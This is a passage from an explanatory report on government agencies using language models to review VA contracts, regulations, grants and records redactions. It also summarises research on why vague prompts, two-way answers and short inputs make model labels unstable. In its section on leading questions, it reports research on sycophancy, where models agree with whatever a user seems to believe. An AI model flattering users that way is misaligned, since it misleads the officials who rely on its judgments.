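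HUD tried to remove several regulations in 2026. In January, it proposed to drop its rules on disparate impact, which concern housing practices that harm one group more than others without intent to discriminate. In May, the Federal Register (2026) published HUD's removal of an environmental review step. In July, HUD proposed to rescind most of a 2024 rule on building in floodplains, according to Orrick's *HUD proposes rollback of 2024 floodplain standard* (2026).

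No public evidence connects any of these three to SweetREX. In the January proposal, HUD points out that its earlier rules set out legal tests that were not explicit in the statute. This resembles the tool's first criterion, but any lawyer who had read *Loper Bright* could have made the same point. HUD based the floodplain proposal on a different executive order from the one behind SweetREX. All three would also be obvious targets for an administration with these priorities, whether or not it used a language model.

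### "Munchable" contracts at Veterans Affairs

VA runs 170 hospitals and nearly 1,200 clinics for US military veterans. Contractors supply many of its services, from nursing staff to internet connections. VA has said it has 76,000 contracts, and the president's 30-day deadline for reviewing grants also applied to them.

Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer and the founder of a small e-commerce company, joined DOGE's team at VA on March 17 with no experience in government or health care. The next day he finished the first version of a program, written with help from AI, that labeled contracts "munchable" if VA could cancel them. ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization, obtained the program and its results from a source and published its investigation in June 2025.

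Lavingia had already put a version of the code online in late March, with the approval of Elon Musk, who then led DOGE. Some VA contractors saw it and wrote to ask Lavingia how they could keep their contracts or why they had lost them. The humanities scholars could not do the same because their letters did not mention ChatGPT.

The program sent each contract to the model twice. The first time, the model extracted basic facts such as the supplier, the contract's total value and a description of the work. The second time, it decided whether the contract was munchable. Both times it received only the first 10,000 characters, or about 2,500 words. The opening pages of a contract usually contain only a sparse summary, and the details of the work come later. Lavingia said he had to use an older OpenAI model that VA was already paying for. Other OpenAI models could accept more than 50 times as much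 text, according to ProPublica's analysis of the prompts.

The Orlando Advocate's republication of that analysis, *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts*, includes the wording of the prompts. The prompts are long and detailed, but some of their instructions are hard to reconcile.

| Keep | Mark as munchable |
|---|---|
| Direct patient care, such as a bedside nurse | Services "multiple layers removed" from veterans' care |
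| Necessary consultants whose work VA could not do itself | Services that VA's own employees could easily provide |
| Maintenance of critical medical equipment | "Healthcare technology management" |
| Audits, inspections and compliance reviews | "Soft services", such as data management and administrative consulting |
| Computer systems that directly support patient care | DEI initiatives, which the prompt does not define |

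In hospitals, healthcare technology management largely means looking after medical equipment, so a contract to service scanners could match both an instruction to keep it and one to cancel it. Lavingia also listed 17 kinds of audit, review and inspection that the model should keep, but the model still marked many audit and compliance contracts as "munchable" because it classed them as soft services.

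The two criteria that mattered most were distance from patient care and whether VA could do the work itself. The model flagged more than 500 contracts for services that Lavingia had listed as easy to bring in-house. It had no information about whether VA had the employees to do that work. VA had a hiring freeze at the time, and Trump officials wanted to cut about 80,000 of its nearly 500,000 workers. The model also flagged contracts for internet service at VA offices, on the grounds that it was several layers removed from patient care and VA could probably provide it in-house.

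In another case, the model wrote "Not found" in every field for the basic facts it was supposed to extract. It still labeled the contract "munchable", meaning that it could be canceled. Its stated reason was that there was no evidence of "essential medical procedures or direct clinical support". The contract was for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely. The prompt provided an "N/A" label for contract amendments, but the parts ProPublica printed include no label for contracts that the model could not judge.

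### The $34 million contracts

The model recorded a value of $34 million for about 1,100 contracts, some worth as little as $35,000. These entries would total more than $37 billion, and anyone who sorted the spreadsheet by value should have noticed the repeated figure.

ProPublica found that values were also wrong when the program had an outdated version of the contract or the model picked an unrelated number from the page. These errors were avoidable, since the government publishes contract values in a database, USASpending. Lavingia said that VA staff later corrected them. The wrong values probably had little effect on the munchable labels, which depended mainly on the type of service, but they would have distorted any estimate of what VA could save.

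Lavingia revised the prompt after looking at earlier results. One part of the prompt lists clarifications "based on past analysis errors", all of them instructions to flag more contracts. Lavingia thought someone at DOGE had probably complained that an earlier version was not aggressive enough. Nobody seems to have made a similar list of contracts the model had flagged by mistake. If people correct only the model's failures to flag contracts, each new version of the prompt will tend to produce more false positives.

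### What happened to the flagged contracts

The program flagged more than 2,000 contracts. Lavingia put those at the top of a list and gave the list to VA employees. He said no contract ended without human review, and told ProPublica, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says." He also thought the 30-day deadline was impossible to meet by hand and "not really possible" even with code.

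VA's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, called the review a "commonsense precedent". He said that contracting experts and senior staff reviewed contracts several times before VA cancelled or reduced them. VA later told ProPublica that its staff had reviewed everything on the munchable list.

VA employees described a less careful process. Many said they could not see who made the final decisions. Before Lavingia arrived, DOGE had sometimes given staff only a few hours to defend a contract, and an internal email limited their justifications to 255 characters. The department was already reviewing contracts under severe time pressure when he delivered his list, though it may not have handled that list in the same way.

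ProPublica found that VA had cancelled at least two dozen of the contracts on the list. They included maintenance for a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research, blood sample analysis for a research project, and tools to measure and improve nursing care. The number may be higher, because VA has released few details. It is unclear whether the model's labels influenced these cancellations.

The tool probably did not play a major part in most of VA's nearly 600 contract cancellations, although press reports often mention it alongside that total. GIJN's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts*, for example, describes AI as having had a prominent role in choosing what to cut. But VA announced 585 terminations in March, according to Washington Technology's *Democrats raise alarm over AI-driven contract cuts at VA* (2025), and Lavingia started only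 in the second half of that month. VA attributed those cuts to a "deliberative, multi-level review".

A ProPublica reporter told GIJN that the results ProPublica obtained also included early attempts to run the program, so some of the errors may have disappeared from later lists. But the missing text and the contradictory instructions were part of the published code, so better proofreading of the results would not have fixed what caused the errors.

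In June 2025, members of the Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee asked VA's inspector general to investigate the cancellations. By then, Democratic staff had examined more than 650 contracts that VA had ended since January. Lavingia had already lost his job after talking to a magazine about his work. He wrote on his blog that he had hoped to speed up veterans' disability claims but never got approval to deploy any such improvement, according to Nextgov's *VA-based DOGE associate gets ‘the boot’ after publicly discussing his work* (2025).

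HUD has since planned to have an AI tool check the invoice or contract behind every payment a grant recipient makes, starting with a pilot of ten recipients at the end of September 2026. Housing advocates worry that officials could use the tool for political purposes and that it would be hardest on small organizations, according to FedScoop's *HUD eyes AI tool to review grant spending. Housing advocates have concerns* (2026). Unlike the VA program, the tool would at least examine the documents that show what the money bought. Like SweetREX, it was missing from HUD's inventory of AI uses.

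### Blacking out public records

US Customs and Border Protection, part of the Department of Homeland Security, planned to have Google's AI tools recommend what to redact in records people request, with employees reviewing the results. Engadget's *The US government plans to use AI to help redact documents* summarizes a Washington Post report on the plan. Homeland Security expected to use AI on more than 10% of its requests, or about 100,000 to 140,000, by the end of September.

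The Post also found that the Interior Department uses Microsoft tools to redact material that may be confidential between attorney and client, and that the Justice Department uses a commercial product to redact video. A FOIA expert at the University of Florida warned that AI could become "a very powerful tool for secrecy". The concern is reasonable, because software can propose redactions quickly, while an employee or a requester still has to spend time challenging them. The same software could also get records to people sooner, which matters because backlogs are growing and the whole document stays secret when nobody has time to process a request.

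The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has published more detailed figures. On November 24, 2026, it described a pilot system that finds duplicate records, helps decide which records a request covers, and proposes redactions for privacy, commercial information and trade secrets. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports two tests.

| | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
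| Documents | 1,102 | 13,456 |
| Pages | 13,089 | 44,811 |
| Processing time | 8 hours 4 minutes | 19 hours 16 minutes |
| Pages per minute | 27 | 39 |

In the first test, the system made 148,813 redactions, or about 11 per page. HHS says human analysts review and approve all of the system's suggestions. At five seconds per redaction, that would take one person more than 200 hours. The eight hours are therefore only a small part of the time needed to release the documents, unless analysts approve redactions in groups or hardly look at them.

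### What an error rate below 5% could mean

HHS also reported an error rate below 5% "for records submitted for review" but did not define an error, so the figure could mean very different things. If it applies to the first test, it has at least three possible readings.

| What HHS may have counted | Most errors that 5% would allow |
|---|---|
| Redactions that were wrong | About 7,400 of 148,813 |
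| Pages with at least one error | About 650 of 13,089 |
| Documents with at least one error | 55 of 1,102 |

The documents in this test had an average of 135 redactions each. If at least 95% of the documents contained no errors, the system did extremely well. If instead 5% of the redactions were wrong, the average document contained almost seven mistakes. That might still be a good result compared with tired human reviewers, but HHS gave no figure for human reviewers.

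An error rate based only on the redactions would also ignore the sensitive passages that the system missed. Suppose a file contains 200 passages that the agency must protect, and the system redacts 100 passages, 95 of them correctly. Its error rate would be 5%, but 105 sensitive passages would remain exposed. In the terms used for the grants on immigration history, its precision would be 95% and its recall 47.5%. To measure recall, analysts have to search the text that the system didn't redact.

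The 5% figure also depends on how HHS identified the errors. If analysts corrected the system's suggestions when they disagreed, the 5% is an override rate, and careless analysts would make the system look better. A stricter test would have analysts redact a random set of documents without seeing the suggestions, then compare their redactions with the system's.

Some types of information are also harder to redact correctly than others. A phone number is easy to recognize, but whether a manufacturing detail is a trade secret can depend on what the company has already made public. A single error rate for all redactions could hide poor results on trade secrets if most of the 148,813 were names and phone numbers. HHS could answer most of these questions by publishing separate counts of wrong and missed redactions for each type of information.

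### The reviews compared

SweetREX had the most detailed criteria of these reviews and gave its model the relevant statutes, so it avoided the most obvious weaknesses of the humanities-grant review. But its default favored deletion, just as the grant review's favored cancellation. The VA program also used a long prompt, but its model was not given most of the contract. In the HHS pilot, an analyst is supposed to approve each redaction, which is a safer default if analysts have enough time to review redactions and reject bad ones.

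| Review | Text the model saw | Criterion | Default | Human check | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities grants, 2025 | A short description | Whether the project relates "at all" to DEI, undefined | Cancel, with few exceptions | Two DOGE officials who did not open the applications | Over 1,400 grants cancelled, including many that ChatGPT had not flagged; a court ruled this unlawful |
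| SweetREX at HUD, 2025 | One section and the statutes cited for it | Nine legal and policy tests | Delete unless staff object | Policy staff, with attorneys editing the drafts | Decisions on 1,083 sections; no repeal publicly traced to the tool |
| VA contracts, 2025 | The first 10,000 characters | Distance from patient care, and whether VA could do the work itself | No fixed rule, but the model counted missing information against a contract | VA employees, under disputed conditions | Over 2,000 flagged; VA cancelled at least two dozen of these |
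| Customs and Border Protection records, 2026 | Records that people have requested | What officers should redact | Recommendations go to staff | Employees review each case | Planned for 100,000 to 140,000 requests across Homeland Security |
| HHS records, 2026 | Records that people have requested | Privacy, commercial information and trade secrets | A redaction needs approval | Analysts approve all suggestions, according to HHS | Pilot, with a stated error rate below 5% |

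## Why does a short, undefined prompt give unreliable answers?

The humanities-grant prompt did not define DEI, asked whether a project related to it "at all", required an answer beginning with "Yes" or "No", and came with only a few lines about each project. Each of these choices can cause errors, and even a long prompt like the one at VA can contain some of them. Researchers have tested several of these weaknesses, mostly on news reports, insurance disputes and court cases rather than grants.

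### An undefined category

A political scientist might give a model thousands of news articles and the prompt "Classify as protest: yes/no". Halterman and Keith (2025) use this example in *What is a protest anyway?* to show how much such a prompt leaves undefined. They compared four codebooks, the written rules that research projects use to label events, and found that each defines a protest differently.

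| Does it count as a protest? | ACE | ACLED | CAMEO | Crowd Counting Consortium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person protesting alone | No, it takes "a large number" | No, it takes at least three | Yes, by implication | Yes, there is no minimum |
| Violence by the protesters | Yes, riots count | No | Yes, as a subtype | Yes |
| A labor strike | Yes | No | Yes, as a subtype | Not recorded, for lack of resources |

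A report of angry young people smashing shop windows could therefore count as a protest in one database but not in another. A research assistant given the one-line prompt would soon ask whether strikes count, and the researcher would have to decide. The model gives every article a plausible label with no request for clarification, which Halterman and Keith call "silent failure".

In 2023, an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to screen its library catalogue for books that a new law prohibited for depicting "sex acts". Librarians might argue about whether, for example, a brief mention counts as a depiction, and parents could ask them to explain their decision. In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) use the case to introduce the wider problem of a model picking one meaning of a disputed term and applying it at scale, without the procedures that let people challenge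 an official interpretation.

Adding a definition helps only if the model follows it. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, tested this by attaching each definition to the wrong label, as if a codebook defined "rally" as a march. On 1,000 reports of US protests, Mistral-7B, a small open model, followed the new definitions 11% of the time and kept the labels' original meanings 56% of the time.

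The evidence on how much definitions affect a model's answers is mixed. *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (2025) reports that models relied heavily on the definitions they received, and that performance dropped significantly when researchers swapped or corrupted them. Swapped definitions are a strange instruction, however. Using correct definitions, Mishra and colleagues found that a full codebook raised a larger model's F1 score from 0.59 to 0.70 on political violence in Pakistan but made almost no difference on US protests.

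"DEI" is a familiar label with many associations, so a model might keep applying the label's usual meaning even if an agency supplied a narrower one. The best test is a document that counts as DEI under the usual meaning but not the narrower one, such as a history of a minority community that involves no training or hiring program.

### A threshold set too low

The phrase "relate at all" is so broad that almost any humanities project could qualify. McMahon describes how ChatGPT flagged a grant for recovering damaged ancient writings attributed to Moses because the writings would provide insight into Jewish thought. Finding out how many answers depended on the words "at all" would require running the prompt again without them.

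A low threshold usually finds more of the documents that belong in the category, but it also flags more that don't. Suppose an agency reviews 1,200 documents, of which 120 belong. With 95% recall, the review finds 114 of them. The table shows what happens to the other 1,080 documents at two levels of specificity.

| | Specificity 80% | Specificity 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged | 114 | 114 |
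| Wrongly flagged | 216 | About 11 |
| Total flagged | 330 | About 125 |
| Precision | 35% | 91% |

With a specificity of 80%, almost two thirds of the flagged documents don't belong in the category. Even if the review found all 120 documents that do belong, precision would rise only to 36% unless specificity also improved. If the documents are grants and the agency cancels every flagged one, it wrongly cancels 216.

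### Only two possible answers

A prompt that allows only "Yes" or "No" leaves no way to mark a document as unclear. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models 138 invented insurance disputes and asked whether the policy covered each loss. The models had to answer yes or no, although people in an earlier study of the same disputes could also answer "can't decide".

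Six of the 15 models gave the same answer to at least 127 of the 138 disputes, and three of the six gave it to all of them. The researchers compare these models to a stopped clock, which is sometimes right by chance. All six were small models, while GPT-4 divided its answers much as the human majority did. A model that repeats one answer still returns valid answers, so nobody would notice the problem without counting how often it gave each one.

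A model that varies its answers can still give a wrong answer with high confidence. In one dispute, a sculptor's insurance policy covered damage from a sudden flow of water from an internal source. She had filled her bathtub with paint, which leaked through the floor when the tub cracked. Only 17% of people thought the policy covered the damage, but GPT-4 strongly favored "yes".

Two-way answers have the advantage of being less sensitive to a prompt's wording. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) asked models to rate the coherence of summaries from one to five, using two wordings of the same instruction. Rewording reduced a model's agreement with itself by 18 percentage points, beyond its usual variation between runs. When the researchers merged the ratings into "high" and "low", the loss fell to 7 points.

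Part of that improvement comes from discarding information, because a two-way label can't show that a document is borderline. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that researchers who sort interviews by theme often put awkward passages in a temporary "miscellaneous" group and return to them later. An agency could similarly use an "unclear" label to set aside documents for people to read.

### A label written before its reason

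A language model writes its answer piece by piece, and each piece depends on the text before it. If the prompt requires the answer to begin with "Yes" or "No", the model writes the label first and then a reason to go with it, so the written reason cannot have influenced the label. Some newer models work through a question before they start the visible answer, which makes the order less important, but the short reason an official reads may still leave out what decided the label.

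Asking for the reasoning first is better, but a sensible argument can still lead to either answer. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) took 500 US appeals court cases that the judges had decided two to one. For each case, they asked each model 20 times to think step by step about which side should win.

A legal expert then compared pairs of answers in which the same model had reached opposite conclusions. The expert found the legal analysis sound in all of them, but the model had weighed the arguments differently each time. In a case about free speech in business, for example, the result depended on whether a restriction went further than necessary, and the same model could argue that it did or that it didn't.

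An official who reads only one of these answers sees a competent argument and cannot tell that another run would have argued the other side equally well. In other experiments, described in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that models often contradicted themselves and then justified the contradiction with flawed reasoning, even though the prompts asked for reasoning.

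### Too little of the document

A short description usually gives a project's subject but not the details of the work, which makes it hard to tell a project that promotes a cause from one that studies it. Each word also has more influence on the answer. A single use of "inclusive" might have little effect in a forty-page application but can decide the answer in a four-line description.

The legal experiment suggests that even a careful summary can mislead. The judges had the full briefs and court record, while the models had summaries averaging 665 words. A model wrote these summaries under instructions to present both sides equally well. The three main models agreed with one another on 70% to 79% of their answers but with the courts on only 46% to 54%. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that the summaries may have tilted the questions toward one side, or that the models may have had similar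 training. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

More text does not necessarily make answers more stable. The summaries ranged from 439 to 963 words, and their length had no measurable effect on the stability of GPT-4o or Claude 3.5, while Gemini 1.5 was slightly less stable on the longer ones. Including more of a document can help because the added text may contain the facts that the criterion depends on.

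### A question that suggests its answer

Models sometimes agree with whatever the user seems to believe, which researchers call sycophancy. A leading question can have a similar effect. In the insurance experiment, Purushothama and colleagues asked models whether they agreed that "John is covered by the insurance", and then whether they agreed that he was not. For Llama-70B, the change in wording shifted the share of "covered" judgments by about 45 percentage points. The version trained to follow instructions overwhelmingly agreed with the statement that John was not covered.

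Hwang and colleagues tested 14 models on pairs of opposite questions, such as whether a comment was toxic and whether it was non-toxic. A consistent model should answer "yes" to one and "no" to the other. GPT-5 gave contradictory answers to an average of 5.8% of the pairs, and the smallest Llama model to 66%. The Llama models leaned slightly toward "yes" and OpenAI's toward "no".

That result makes McMahon's explanation of the humanities-grant answers less certain. McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred from DOGE's repeated requests that the officials wanted reasons to call grants DEI, and then supplied them. But if DOGE submitted each description separately, the model had no earlier requests from which to infer this. The prompt also asked for a factual answer and did not mention cancellation. The words "at all" may have hinted at the desired answer, but the undefined category and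 low threshold could have produced the same results without sycophancy.

### Different words and different runs

Two prompts that mean the same thing can produce different labels. Purushothama and colleagues asked 15 models about 138 insurance disputes, wording the question nine ways for each dispute. The model gave the same judgment under every wording in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute.

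Some of the wordings were confusing even for people, such as asking whether the model disagreed that John was not covered, so the test makes the models look worse than they would in normal use. GPT-4 gave the same judgment under at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 of the 138 disputes. But even without the four most troublesome wordings, models were unanimous only 33% of the time. The researchers also describe an earlier experiment in which the legal scholar Jonathan Choi rephrased five legal questions 2,000 times each and found that the answers varied considerably with the wording.

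Bellibatlu and colleagues used milder changes, such as replacing "factually correct" with "accurate". They also repeated each prompt unchanged, to separate the effect of the wording from ordinary variation between runs. Across 24 models, rewording reduced agreement on factual statements by an average of 5.7 percentage points. The effect on accuracy can be much larger. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) reports that accuracy on one task, sorting questions by type, ranged from 61% to 90%, and describes relying on a single prompt as "methodologically dangerous".

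An official can't tell whether a prompt is reliable just by reading it. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared 50 prompts on features such as length, sentence structure and choice of verb. None of these features predicted how closely different models' answers to the same prompt would agree.

Answers can also change when the prompt stays the same. Models have a setting called temperature that controls how random their answers are. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme set it to zero for their three main models, but over 20 runs Claude 3.5 still changed its answer at least once on 10.6% of the legal questions, GPT-4o on 43%, and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. The questions came from cases that had divided experienced judges, so most government documents should be easier. In the JudgeSense tests, Claude Haiku gave the same answer on a second run for all 250 factual statements.

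The software around the model also affects how consistent its answers are. When Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Haiku through an agent program that handled the statements in batches of fifty, its agreement with itself fell from 100% to 91%. An agency that tests a prompt one document at a time and then submits a whole spreadsheet may therefore get less consistent results than it did in testing.

### Do newer models do better?

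Newer models have generally been steadier, though the tests compare only a few of them directly.

| Test | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory answers to opposite questions (Hwang and colleagues) | GPT-4o: 7.6% | GPT-5: 5.8% |
| Changed verdicts on factual statements after rewording (Bellibatlu and colleagues) | Earlier Gemini Flash: 10.4% | Gemini 3.7 Flash: 2.4% |
| Legal questions with a changed answer in 20 runs (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme) | GPT-4o: 43% of 500 | o1: 28% of 50 |

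The o1 result is more impressive than it looks because that model's temperature was fixed at a setting that allows more randomness. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three other recent models were also consistent, each giving the same verdict after rewording on at least nine of ten moral dilemmas. With only ten pairs, though, the true rates could be quite different.

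Recent or large models are not always stable. Llama 4 Scout was fairly new, but it was the least stable of the 16 models that Bellibatlu and colleagues could compare on all their tasks. In the Qwen3 family, larger models were not consistently more stable than smaller ones. Even at Gemini 3.7 Flash's rate of 2.4%, about 29 labels in a review of 1,200 documents would depend on how the prompt was worded.

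A model can also be consistently wrong. For example, one that answers "Yes" to every question is perfectly consistent but wrong whenever the correct answer is "No". Agreement with human labels can be misleading because some of it happens by chance. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) examined about 541,000 judgments by 21 models and warned that raw agreement overstates how well a model can tell good answers from bad.

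### Why one prompt repeats the same mistake

If a model treats preserving old objects as a form of inclusion, it will tend to do so for every archive and museum in the spreadsheet. The 216 wrongly flagged documents in the earlier example would then come mostly from one kind of applicant. Human reviewers also make mistakes, but one may be too strict about museums and another too lenient about films. A supervisor can see from their disagreements where the criterion is unclear.

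Independent mistakes can cancel out. Suppose three reviewers each misjudge 20% of documents, and their errors are unrelated. Their majority vote would be wrong on only about 10% of documents, because at least two reviewers would have to misjudge the same one. But if a single model gets 20% wrong because it misreads the criterion, a majority vote over three runs would still get 20% wrong.

Using several models helps less than one might expect. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite a study in which the errors of nine leading models overlapped so much that together the models provided only about as much information as two independent votes. An unclear codebook can cause such overlap. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) examines labels for whether speakers claim credit or share it. The codebook didn't say whether speakers were claiming credit when they described a good outcome they had helped bring about.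 One model wrongly labeled 12 credit-sharing documents as credit-claiming, and a second model made the same mistake on eight of them.

Random changes between runs overlap much less across models. Only 24 of the 500 legal questions produced unstable answers from all three main models. A vote among several prompts or models can therefore remove much of the random variation, but not a misunderstanding that they all share. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* reports that majority voting made model labeling competitive with manual coding.

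Human reviewers can also share a misunderstanding, especially if they all received the same vague instruction. A model's repeated mistake may even be easier to fix, because someone can change the prompt and rerun the whole review in an afternoon. But they have to notice the mistake first, and consistent answers give them little reason to check.

### What a stronger model can and cannot fix

A stronger model should contradict itself less often, handle awkward wording better and follow a written definition more closely. One that accepts longer documents would also let the agency submit whole contracts instead of only the first few pages.

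Halterman and Keith simulated what happens when a researcher wants to count peaceful protests but leaves "peaceful" out of the codebook, or makes a similar omission. A more accurate model made the estimates less variable, but they were still wrong on average. Correcting the results with labels from human experts didn't help either if the experts used the same incomplete codebook. A very capable model might point out that the category is unclear and suggest definitions, but someone with the authority to choose would still have to pick one.

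Using a stronger model also wouldn't make an unlawful criterion lawful. McMahon ruled that the humanities cancellations violated constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection. A model that applied Fox's test perfectly would still have listed projects for DOGE to cancel because they were about a particular race, religion or sex.

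## How accurate are models when the review is carefully designed?

Several funders and research groups have tested models with far better instructions than those in the humanities-grant prompt. They wrote out the criteria, chose which parts of each document the model should read, and compared its answers with those of qualified people. The models did very well at finding provisions in a legal code and fairly well at checking invoices, but they were poor at predicting which research proposals experts would favor.

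### How often human reviewers agree

Jerrim (2019), in *Peer-review of grant proposals*, analyzed 15,000 reviews of 4,000 social science proposals. Different reviewers' scores for the same proposal had a correlation of only 0.2, where 0 means the scores are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together exactly. Reviewers nominated by the applicants were generous, and their scores did not correlate with those of independent reviewers. A single negative review cut a proposal's chance of funding from about 55% to about 25%, even if its other scores were high.

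Rankings also change between stages of the same competition. The La Caixa Foundation, a large Spanish charity, ranks health research proposals after written reviews and again after interviews. In 2020, proposals moved by an average of almost four places in a list of twelve (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals*, 2024). Some of that movement is reasonable, since an interview can reveal things that a written proposal doesn't.

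Since reviewers disagree this much, no model could match all of them. A fairer test is whether a model agrees with them about as well as another reviewer would.

### Scoring research applications

Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, made that comparison on 2,267 applications to two British research councils. The applications were confidential, so the researchers had to use a secure system without internet access. They tested six small and medium-sized models that could run there, using prompts based on the councils' published criteria. The best was Google's Gemma 3 27B, which scored each application ten times under slightly different wordings, and the researchers averaged the scores.

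The model gave nearly every application a similar, fairly high score, so the researchers compared rankings instead of the scores themselves.

| Who is compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Two reviewers | 0.24 |
| The model and one reviewer | 0.19 |
| The model and the average of the reviewers | 0.26 |
| Two members of the final panel | 0.38 |
| The model and one panel member | 0.14 |

The model was somewhat worse than one more human reviewer would have been, even though its 0.26 is higher than the reviewers' 0.24. The 0.26 is its correlation with the reviewers' average score, which is easier to match than a single score because some of the reviewers' individual quirks cancel out. A person who agreed with each of three reviewers at 0.24 would have a correlation with their average of about 0.34, or 3 × 0.24 ÷ √(3 + 6 × 0.24). The same formula turns the model's 0.19 correlation with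 individual reviewers into about 0.26, which matches what the researchers measured.

The gap is wider for the final panel, but panel members had read the reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own scores. This probably made them agree more with one another, and the model did not have those scores or comments.

If someone used the model's scores to pick the better of two applications, the choice would match the reviewers' average 57% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Thelwall and colleagues consider this too weak for final decisions, but suggest that a model might replace one reviewer at the first stage or help identify the weakest proposals.

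These results may understate what models can do. Gemma received only two sections of each application, and much stronger models exist, though a funder may not be allowed to send them confidential proposals. But more text might not help. In an earlier study of 142 Swedish medical proposals, which Thelwall and colleagues cite, the same model's correlation with experts was 0.33 when it read titles and summaries and 0.24 when it read the full texts. With so few proposals, the difference could be chance.

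### Splitting the judgment into smaller checks

A reviewer's score for a proposal combines many smaller judgments about its budget, methods and staff. Varapaev, Chetvergov and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, describe a system that makes these judgments separately. They divided a foundation's scoring guide into 8 criteria, 37 subcriteria and 228 "aspects". One aspect is whether the costs fit the planned activities and the number of people the project would serve.

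For each subcriterion, the software gives the model the sections of the application that should contain the evidence. The model must score each aspect, cite its evidence, and flag anything missing. The software then combines the results into a score and a comment for each criterion. A reviewer can trace both back to the evidence and edit them. The 35 test applications needed about 85 requests each, at an average of 34 seconds per request, or roughly 48 minutes per application if the requests run one after another.

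The researchers first compared SAGE's scores with 105 reviews that people had written before the system existed. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. SAGE's kappa was 0.29, and its scores averaged 0.57 points higher than the reviewers' on a five-point scale. Splitting up the work made the scores easier to check, but they still did not closely match the experts' scores.

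Another way to test a model is to damage a proposal deliberately and check whether the model detects the damage. Thorne, James and colleagues did this with six real computer science proposals in *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (2026). They prepared 42 kinds of damage, such as inflating a budget, removing a key member of staff or deleting the explanation of an abbreviation. A model then reviewed each damaged version in a single pass, section by section, or as a "council" of five invented reviewers with a chair who combined their comments.

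The table gives the share of planted flaws that the model clearly identified as problems.

| Type of flaw | Single pass | Section by section | Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with the funding call | 35% | 53% | 32% |
| Funding | 26% | 36% | 25% |
| Timeline | 21% | 27% | 14% |
| Impact | 4% | 30% | 4% |
| Staff and skills | 7% | 11% | 7% |
| Clarity | 1% | 15% | 2% |
| All | 15% | 28% | 14% |

Reading section by section nearly doubled the detection rate and made the scores steadier. About half of the variation in the scores reflected real differences between versions of the proposals, compared with 14% for the single pass and 11% for the council. The council used far more computing than a single pass and was no better. All five members were the same model with different instructions, so they probably missed many of the same things.

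Models score low on clarity partly because they can usually guess what an unexplained abbreviation means, so they don't object to it, even though it might confuse a human reviewer from another specialty. The best result, on fit with the funding call, should also be read with caution, because Thorne and colleagues tested it by altering the funder's call for proposals instead of the proposals. They suspect that the model noticed departures from the usual form of such documents.

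The experiment used one fairly small model, GPT-OSS-20B, and some of the 42 flaws were subtle. It didn't test human reviewers, so it doesn't show how many of the flaws a busy person would have caught.

### What agreement with reviewers can prove

SAGE's results improved sharply in a second test, in which the foundation's reviewers went back to the same 35 applications and read SAGE's drafts before entering their own scores. This time the kappa was 0.58. On the criterion for an organization's capacity, it rose from 0.02 to 0.55.

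The drafts may have improved the new scores by pointing reviewers to evidence that the original reviewers had overlooked, or the reviewers may have just moved toward the drafts' scores. Varapaev and colleagues acknowledge that seeing the drafts may have influenced the results, and suggest a trial that gives SAGE to some reviewers at random. The same problem affects their comparison with a simpler system, which used one prompt per criterion and reached a kappa of 0.33. SAGE had an advantage because the reviewers had read its drafts but not the simpler system's.

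In a similar case, a model summarized companies' applications to a Portuguese program that helps small companies expand abroad, and researchers measured how closely its summaries resembled the reviewers' own. On one measure, where 1 means identical, the similarity was 0.77 for 50 old applications that people had reviewed without the model. It rose to 0.99 for 11 new ones after reviewers started using it. The rise mainly indicates that reviewers kept the model's text, which would happen whether or not the summaries were accurate. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (Marques, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) instead treats the rise as a gain in consistency.

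The British government's evaluation of Consult has a related weakness, because both reviewers started from the tool's suggested themes. We therefore can't infer from their 65% agreement how often they would have agreed with each other, or with the tool, if each had sorted the responses alone.

Independent scores are better evidence, but disagreement among reviewers limits how closely a model can match them. If a model predicted exactly the average score that a very large group of reviewers would give each British application, its correlation with the average of only three reviewers would still be about 0.7, because three people's scores contain a good deal of chance. Gemma's correlation of 0.26 is well below that limit, so disagreement among reviewers explains only part of its poor result.

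A high correlation could also mean that the model has learned the reviewers' biases. If reviewers have tended to mark down applicants who write awkward English, a model that learns to do the same will agree with them more closely. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues cite earlier researchers who suggested using such models to uncover reviewers' biases instead of replacing the reviewers. Thelwall and colleagues point out that judging projects by their results is unfair to good ideas that fail through bad luck. Funders would also have no results to judge for projects that never received money.

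Checking individual claims is more informative than comparing scores. SAGE's drafts for the 35 applications contained 1,584 claims. The reviewers' comments confirmed 51% of them, disputed 19% and did not address the rest, so reviewers disputed more than a quarter of the claims they addressed. Typical problems were errors in budget arithmetic, evidence placed under the wrong criterion, and too much credit for good intentions. These figures are approximate because a language model matched the claims to the comments.

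### Screening out weak proposals

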